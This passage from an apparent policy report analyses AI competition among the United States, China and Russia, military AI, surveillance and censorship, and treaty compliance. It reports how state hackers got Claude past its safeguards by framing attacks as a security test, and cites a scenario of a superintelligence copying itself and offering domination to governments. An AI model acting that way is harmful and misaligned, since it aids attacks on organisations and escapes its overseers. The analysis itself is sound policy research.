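Russia is unlikely to take the lead by building on foreign models. A developer with little compute can improve a published model at particular tasks, but will struggle to make it much more capable in general. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop new releases, Russia could keep working on existing models, but without better foreign ones its progress would probably be slow. It could still use the models it already has for cyberattacks, which do not require the world's best system.

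Russia could catch up with the leader immediately by stealing its model. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a few thousand H100-equivalents would be enough to run a stolen one. In an open race, the leaders would release something better within months and Russia could not train a successor, but under a pause the stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the pause lasted. An agreement between the United States and China would not prevent such a theft unless it also required their companies to protect model parameters against foreign intelligence services.

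Hosting others' data centres is the route that Russian officials advertise most. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, told the AI Journey conference that Chinese and "even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects, including data centres, but he named no partner in the remarks that Defence24 quotes. Cheap energy is an attraction, but Kiselev argues that no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its clients' data. He also mentions that Russian energy companies are spending their own money on air defence. The risk of attack would worry anyone planning to build a data centre next to a power station.

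If foreign companies did build in Russia, the country would gain a frontier system only if it seized the chips or the owners let it use them. Washington and Beijing could prevent law-abiding companies from using Russia to avoid their limits by applying those limits to American and Chinese firms wherever they build. This might not stop a government that secretly wanted to evade the agreement.

All of this assumes that the sanctions last. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump rejected new sanctions on Russia, and American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators resumed talks in November 2026. Russia's weakness in AI depends partly on American policy, because a peace settlement that lifted the restrictions on chips would make both domestic training and hosting much easier.

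### Blocking an agreement, or sheltering those who break it

A state that cannot win a race can still obstruct an agreement that needs its consent. Russia could use its veto in the UN Security Council to prevent the Council from punishing a violator. It has voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and it belongs to the Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation. It can also promote its own texts. According to Defence24, a UN General Assembly committee has approved a Russian resolution on AI.

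But a limit the United States and China set for themselves would not need Russia's approval. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Trump's talk of guardrails for AI concerned only himself and Xi, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin can weaken a declaration he signs, but he has much less influence over an agreement between the other two.

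Russia could pose a more serious threat by harbouring violators, which requires neither a vote nor a frontier laboratory. It could let a foreign developer train a forbidden model on its territory, or resell chips to a buyer who could not get them legally. Either would take hardware that Russia does not have. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China or belong to their companies, so the violator most able to use Russia as a refuge would be one of these two signatories, or a company acting outside its government's control. The United States and China would therefore have to watch each other's dealings with Russia more closely than Russia's own laboratories.

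Russia also has some reason not to spoil an agreement, because a pause would hold back the two leading countries and Moscow would lose nothing. Putin might still withhold his cooperation to get more in return, and he would most obviously ask for an end to the restrictions on chips. The other two countries would be unwise to agree unless Russia accepted inspectors along with the chips, because its shortage of compute is the main reason its cheating would do so little harm.

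## How military uses of AI push states to compete, and where they have agreed limits

Russia lacks the compute to compete at the frontier of AI, but it can still use AI in its weapons. A drone can recognise a tank with one small commercial processor, and a hacker can download a capable model for free. Armed forces therefore want AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence, and some of those reasons make it hard for one state to refrain from using AI militarily while another pursues it.

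### Faster decisions

When a missile is seconds away, a crew that waits for a person to approve each shot may fire too late. If one side automates approval, the other has to do the same or lose more exchanges. Similarly, in cyber defence, an analyst who reads every alert cannot keep up with software that moves through a network in minutes. Both sides may end up giving machines decisions they would have preferred to keep. Rendall and colleagues warn that this trend toward automated warfare leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Two automated systems could also respond to each other several times before anyone on either side understood the first move.

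A state gains from automating its weapons before its rivals only if those weapons identify targets accurately enough. Ships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which are easier to identify because few other objects approach a ship so fast and so low. Telling a soldier from a civilian is much harder, and a mistaken shot could start the war that the weapon was meant to deter.

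Military leaders also talk about adopting AI quickly. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to do what its developers intend, so Hegseth was openly accepting the extra risk that racing brings.

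### Civilian models in military hands

A model that summarises company reports can also summarise intercepted messages, and one that plans deliveries can also plan an army's supplies. In late 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce this once the researchers had the model's parameters.

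The American strategy depends on the same overlap between commercial and military AI. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth described the military's transformation as a race driven by commercial innovation. A rival that wanted to slow the Pentagon's progress would also have to slow OpenAI, Google and the rest of the industry.

Governments would struggle to limit military AI without also limiting civilian AI, because the two are hard to tell apart. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that anyone could distinguish them from outside a data centre. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, he sees some hope in checks built into the chips and software. Without such checks, a state that fears its rival's military AI has to ask for limits on general-purpose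 models, and those limits would also deprive it of the models' economic benefits.

Limits on what a weapon may do avoid this problem, since a government can promise to keep a person in charge of a missile without giving up any AI models. But these limits raise another problem because software determines whether the person is in charge.

### Weapons that inspectors cannot count

Inspectors can count missile silos, and a state needs years to build more of them. But a drone that needs its operator's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and the owner could remove that requirement from thousands of drones at once with a software update the night after an inspection.

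A cautious general who cannot see a rival's software will assume that the rival has removed the human from the decision and will prepare to do the same, which deepens the security dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, acknowledges that international restrictions on AI in nuclear forces would be hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves. Such limits can prevent accidents at home, but they do little to reassure a rival that cannot see them.

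War reduces some of the uncertainty about an enemy's weapons. Ukrainian engineers take apart captured Russian drones to examine their processors and code. The United States and China have no comparable access to each other's weapons, which leaves more room to assume the worst.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and Fearon's reply

Nuclear deterrence requires a state to be able to strike back after a surprise attack. Submarines and lorry-mounted launchers make this possible because they are hard to find. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI could locate them all, or improve missile defence enough to stop the few surviving missiles.

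China has the most to fear, because its arsenal is the smallest of the three. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had deployed 1,770 and Russia 1,710. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack. It would also have a strong reason to race for the same AI.

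James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks this fear is mostly mistaken. In the same RAND collection, he points out that an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. In an invented example, a defender has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all 20 only 36% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it would still miss at least one launcher in almost one attempt out of five, and a surviving launcher could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

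The defender can also make an attack harder by deploying decoys and by disconnecting the computers that control its nuclear weapons from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences improved greatly, the defender could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves.

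If Fearon is right, a main premise of the argument for racing is weak. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. A nuclear-armed China or Russia that came second in AI would be even harder to conquer or disarm. Fearon grants that his reply might fail if an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the worst problem in that case.

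AI could make nuclear war more likely without giving any state the ability to win one. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if groundless, could make a government quick to fire. Fearon accepts that a state's efforts to restore its deterrent could be dangerous. One countermeasure he mentions, hiding nuclear weapons inside a rival's country, would terrify the rival if it found out.

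### What the three states are fielding

The United States has said the most about its plans. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said he would treat barriers to data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation" as operational risks. A special team can waive any such requirement not written into law. Testing is how an army learns that a weapon misidentifies its targets, though some of these barriers are surely just paperwork. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability had not passed by late November.

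China's military writers call their goal "intelligentized" warfare, with AI used throughout sensors, command posts and weapons. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Xi told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones. Outsiders know much more about China's ambitions than about how its systems would perform, because a parade cannot show how well a drone acts without its operator and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

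The war between Russia and Ukraine provides the best evidence from combat, where jamming can be as strong a reason to use autonomous drones as the need for speed. A pilot who steers a drone by radio often loses the signal just before impact. Both sides therefore use software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone over the last stretch. A March 2025 CSIS study of Ukrainian forces estimated that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army that gave it up would need several times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

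An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone with such guidance is close to doing this but does not yet. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using an Nvidia processor. The service has an interest in publicising Russia's use of Western parts, and one model does not show that Russia uses such drones widely. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, but not widely.

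Hackers linked to states already leave much of their work to AI. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping with a legitimate security test. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for releasing too little technical detail for others to check its account.

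Russia's best-documented case involved a Chinese model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to Qwen through Hugging Face and received commands to run on the infected computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

Much of the public evidence on cyber operations comes from American companies and from Ukraine, which have little reason to expose American operations. A lack of public evidence about American operations therefore does not mean that the United States holds back.

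### Human control of nuclear weapons

Despite these pressures, the nuclear powers broadly agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this in November 2024, while China was resisting wider talks on nuclear arms. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments by Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026.

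The commitments differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American policy also requires a human "in the loop" for the steps that inform the president and carry out the order. The Pentagon has long defined a human in the loop as an operator who must select and authorise each target, and a human "on the loop" as one who can stop the machine but need not approve its actions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that each country defines human control differently. Russia has rejected the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it clearly. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

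A person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for the information behind it. If an AI misread radar data and reported an attack, and the president had ten minutes to respond, the president would be deciding on the basis of a false report that nobody had time to check. For reasons like this, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

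New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the Biden-Xi statement as "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial counterexample. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that Russia could automate nuclear use again, and Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A promise from Moscow to keep humans in control may therefore be worth more than one from Washington, but it is also harder for outsiders to check.

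Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI", the administration's name for AI, should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent did not define "major", and a single drone strike would probably not count, so both armed forces could keep developing the weapons they are most likely to use.

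### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

For weapons below the nuclear level, a large majority of states wants binding rules and the main military powers do not. The General Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind anyone, but they show where governments stand. United Nations records of the 2023 vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), give these results, including two votes on related subjects:

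| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |

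In 2024 the committee approved the autonomous-weapons resolution by 161 votes to three, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Russia again voted against it, and the United States again voted for it. In October 2026, 163 states supported a stronger text that called for negotiations.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's military-AI resolution in 2024 but against it in 2025, because it feared a first step toward global governance of the technology. Yet the 2025 text mainly arranged for states to meet and exchange views. The United States, Britain, France and Russia also voted against a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, even though all four say they maintain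 both. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, since it covered entire command and communications systems, or to letting the Assembly set terms for their nuclear forces.

China's abstentions fit the position it has taken in Geneva since 2018, when it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To qualify, a weapon had to kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop once started, among other criteria. Armies have little reason to want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up its drones.

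Many governments have also declined to sign voluntary principles. Governments have met since 2023 at a series of conferences on responsible military AI, and the United States endorsed the document from the 2024 meeting in South Korea. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third meeting, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed a list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the principles were not legally binding.

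The most formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that its members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty.

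The talks failed to produce a ban. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled, and names the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. After a night of talks, the parties agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a treaty was still open, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the same states will be able to block a treaty in 2028.

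### Why one limit was easier than the other

Most of the difference comes from how much each limit would require governments to give up. Promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons required neither government to do anything new. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC the United States "must stay ahead" in AI and that the understanding with Xi had nothing to do with competition. With battlefield drones, each side has an incentive to compete, because an army whose drones can find their targets despite jamming does better whether or not its enemy has the same ability. This makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma.

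Armies also find a weapon harder to give up the more they rely on it. Under a ban, Russia would have to give up weapons it uses at the front, and the United States is planning a command for autonomous warfare. None of the seven countries that proposed negotiations is a leading maker of AI weapons. If the technology keeps spreading, a ban will probably be harder to accept after two more years of talks, because more armies will have trained and bought equipment to use it.

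Verification matters less when neither side expects to gain by breaking a promise, which is why the promise about nuclear decisions was easy to make even though nobody can inspect it. It matters more where a state could gain by cheating, as with drones, but there inspectors would have to check software that the owner can change overnight. Even good inspections would not have satisfied the United States in 2025, when it objected to global governance in principle. It had supported similar resolutions a year earlier under a different president, so military need cannot explain every vote.

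Like a limit on drones, a limit on frontier AI would require states to give up some military capability, because armed forces increasingly depend on the commercial models it would hold back. But inspectors would be much more likely to find the data centres that frontier training requires than to notice a change in a drone's software, so states willing to accept a limit on frontier AI could at least ask for proof that others were complying too.

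## How AI for surveillance and censorship changes what governments want

A government deciding whether to limit AI has to consider its uses in policing as well as in war. Rulers who fear their own population can use AI to watch people, sort what they write and influence what they read, and are unlikely to give up these tools. But they would lose much from a limit on frontier AI only if the tools worked well and needed the most advanced systems.

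### What police and censors do with AI

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among people on file. Police with enough street cameras can use it to identify people in a crowd or follow a person across a city. China's Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras with number-plate readers and digital maps, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). Another Chinese system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks people's behaviour for signs of instability. Officials sometimes intervene based on uncertain predictions.

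Censors use AI because there is too much online for people to read. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and platforms such as WeChat and Weibo scan their posts and pictures automatically. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality, which vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Law adds that human censors still decide ambiguous cases.

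General-purpose chatbots can help to build surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug software for monitoring social media. The users also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights, and to draft promotional material about passing the software's results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents.

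Governments can also influence the answers of chatbots they don't own. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that models are more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but the paper's case study of China supports the explanation that state media end up in the training data.

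### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

The best evidence on whether these tools work comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial recognition companies. One city police department in Heilongjiang Province wanted a system covering at least 30 million people.

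Chinese security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures normally vary, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues ran a second analysis using only unrest they could attribute to the weather. Thunder, for example, affects whether people in one place protest on a day when others in China are protesting, but it gives the police no other reason to buy cameras or software. In that analysis the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. After unrest, the agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

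It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, since police buy the most AI where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

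This second result is less certain than the first. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the effect of AI without cameras is significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The weather is random, but the places with the most police AI may differ from the rest in ways nobody measured. Past unrest and police hiring, two likely explanations, did not account for the result.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first security contract after a period of unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

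### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
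|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for its other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no similar decline in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems.

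A count of deals does not show how buyers used the systems, and the contract's value was known for only about 5% of deals. The table also shows that mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems per country as the rest, partly because they are richer. Police everywhere want to find suspects, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that the spread of surveillance is not confined to authoritarian states. A treaty against facial recognition would therefore meet resistance in democracies too.

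### Why predicting dissent is harder than recognising a face

Police can match a face to a photograph on file much more easily than they can predict which unknown citizen will protest next month. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If the police raised the threshold for an alarm, they would flag fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

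The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that a perfect police state is mathematically out of reach. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in a scan of a million people, and a police force could investigate them all. A regime may also tolerate many mistakes if an alarm leads only to a warning phone call.

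Poor data quality is harder to fix. People change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for, and officials send their superiors the figures that make them look good. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. An AI trained on those codes would have learned something false about who was infected.

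Censorship also damages the data used to train AI. People who fear punishment say less or use coded language, which leaves AI with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. The political scientist Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Its accuracy was even lower during crises, when a regime needs it most.

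Posts from freer countries can fill some of the gap, but Law notes that Chinese coded language often differs quite a lot from political talk on Western platforms. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more compute, more data and different algorithms would not be enough to solve the problem. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had independently made a very similar argument in Foreign Affairs. One of the three later wrote that they had made sweeping claims, while Yang had tested his (*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Crooked Timber, 2023).

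These doubts are compatible with the results from China, since facial recognition can help police find known protesters even if it can't predict who will protest next. AI seems to give a government that fears unrest a real but limited advantage, which is enough reason to keep buying it.

### What a limit on frontier AI would leave alone

A government with such tools will not give up AI altogether. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military spending of 1,189.9 billion. The figure is uncertain because the institute belongs to a rival government and Beijing does not disclose this spending, but domestic security plainly matters a great deal to China. China would almost certainly reject an agreement that banned facial recognition or automated censorship.

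A limit on frontier development would have little effect on this surveillance and censorship. The systems in the Chinese study date from before ChatGPT, and anyone can download a language model that can sort messages. Even Russia, which has hardly any compute, can run such systems. For example, cameras in the Moscow metro identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. China and Russia could therefore accept a cap on frontier training without weakening their police, which gives them one less reason to refuse it or cheat.

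They would give up some future improvements, since a more capable model might understand coded jokes better or read millions of private conversations more cheaply. But if Yang is right, the main obstacle is a shortage of honest data, which a better model would not fix.

Governments could find verification harder to accept than the limit itself. Inspectors looking for forbidden training would want to enter large data centres, some of which may also run police systems. A government that hides its surveillance from its own citizens will hesitate to let foreigners see it. Negotiators would have to find checks that show whether a data centre is training a large model without revealing whom the police are watching.

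A frontier limit would be easier for Beijing to accept because it could keep using AI against its critics, but that makes cooperation uncomfortable for democracies. A pause might even help China's police, because chips no longer used to train new models could run surveillance software. If Washington released more chips to China in exchange for restraint, some of those could also be used for surveillance.

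Democratic governments could demand limits on surveillance as part of an agreement on AI development, but this would probably prevent an agreement. They can restrict their own exports of surveillance technology without China's consent. That would not stop China from using or selling its own systems, but it would keep the dispute over surveillance out of the negotiations on AI development.

### Why a censor might fear its own models

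Governments that depend on censorship have a particular reason to worry about AI they cannot control. Search engines were fairly easy to censor because their results were predictable, according to CEPA's *Part One Watch Out Russia and China AI Is a Threat*, and China accepted Google as long as it obeyed the censors. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so censors cannot read all its answers in advance.

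China responded with rules in the summer of 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage subversion or separatism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed registration. During a campaign in 2025, the internet regulator got companies to block politically sensitive content more effectively.

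Pan and Xu looked for effects of these rules by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

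Chinese training data cannot fully explain the difference, because the Chinese models also refused far more often than foreign ones when the questions were in English. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect, but its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. Most of the models date from 2023 and are now old.

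If the rules are the main cause, China's government is willing to accept less useful AI in return for political control. It already has officials who can delay a model's release, and they could help enforce an international limit at home. But these officials review what a model writes, and a model could refuse every forbidden question and still resist being shut down. Strict censorship is therefore weak evidence that the government is concerned about losing control of AI. Chinese companies are free to publish open-weight models whose censorship foreign users can remove, which suggests that the government worries mainly about what people in China read.

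A government that fears AI it can't control may also build more of its own. Putin wants Russian models partly because he thinks foreign ones would pass foreign values on to their users. A ruler who worries about this would resist depending on a rival's AI, even under an agreement that froze the rival's lead.

Loss of control should frighten a dictator more. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined a superintelligence sending copies of itself to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. It could make the same offer to a dictator's generals. Yet a dictator may be among the last to notice the danger. Officials who hide bad news would have reason to play down signs that an AI was deceiving its operators. So would the companies that Anastasopoulos and Lian say overstate their systems' reliability. Chinese leaders might learn more from foreign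 tests of Chinese models than from their subordinates' reports.

### The fear of permanent dictatorship

In democracies, the fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is one of the main reasons to race. Today's dictators depend on soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who pay for both, and any of these people can refuse. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but millions of people still took to the streets in January 2026, and the regime needed armed people who were willing to kill to stay in power. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

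AI that could replace soldiers, police and officials would end a dictator's dependence on them. It might also help a regime survive its founder's death, which often puts dictatorships at risk. Such AI would have to be far more capable than facial recognition software, so studies of facial recognition provide little evidence on whether permanent dictatorship is possible. A limit on frontier AI would hold back the systems that might make it possible.

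But the same AI could free an American president or the head of a company from relying on other people. Officials could no longer stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out, and a court would have nobody to enforce its rulings. This is one way an American victory could end American democracy, as Katzke and Futerman fear. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

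Supporters of racing can fairly answer that the two risks are unequal. A democracy has a free press, courts and rival parties that might stop such a takeover, while in China one party already holds power. If a Chinese victory would lead to permanent dictatorship 90% of the time and an American one 20% of the time, an American victory would remove most of the danger. But these figures are invented, and the second would be higher if the United States won through a secret, hurried project controlled by a few people.

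People who race because they fear dictatorship therefore have reason to insist that no single person or office control the resulting AI. They also have reason to want a verifiable agreement, because a pause would keep such AI from leaders in both countries while it lasted.

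## How states have behaved under earlier arms and environmental treaties

A pause would keep dangerous AI from dictators only if they observed it, and many people expect them to sign and then cheat. History partly supports this expectation. The Soviet Union and Russia secretly violated several arms treaties, and Chinese factories violated an environmental one. But authoritarian governments have kept other important treaties for decades, and the United States has left agreements that the other side was keeping.

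### Four violations and how they came to light

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the convention, signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people.

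In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly asked for an explanation in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia then let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same, as Finke notes.

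The lack of inspections also meant that no country could prove it was complying. President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing it.

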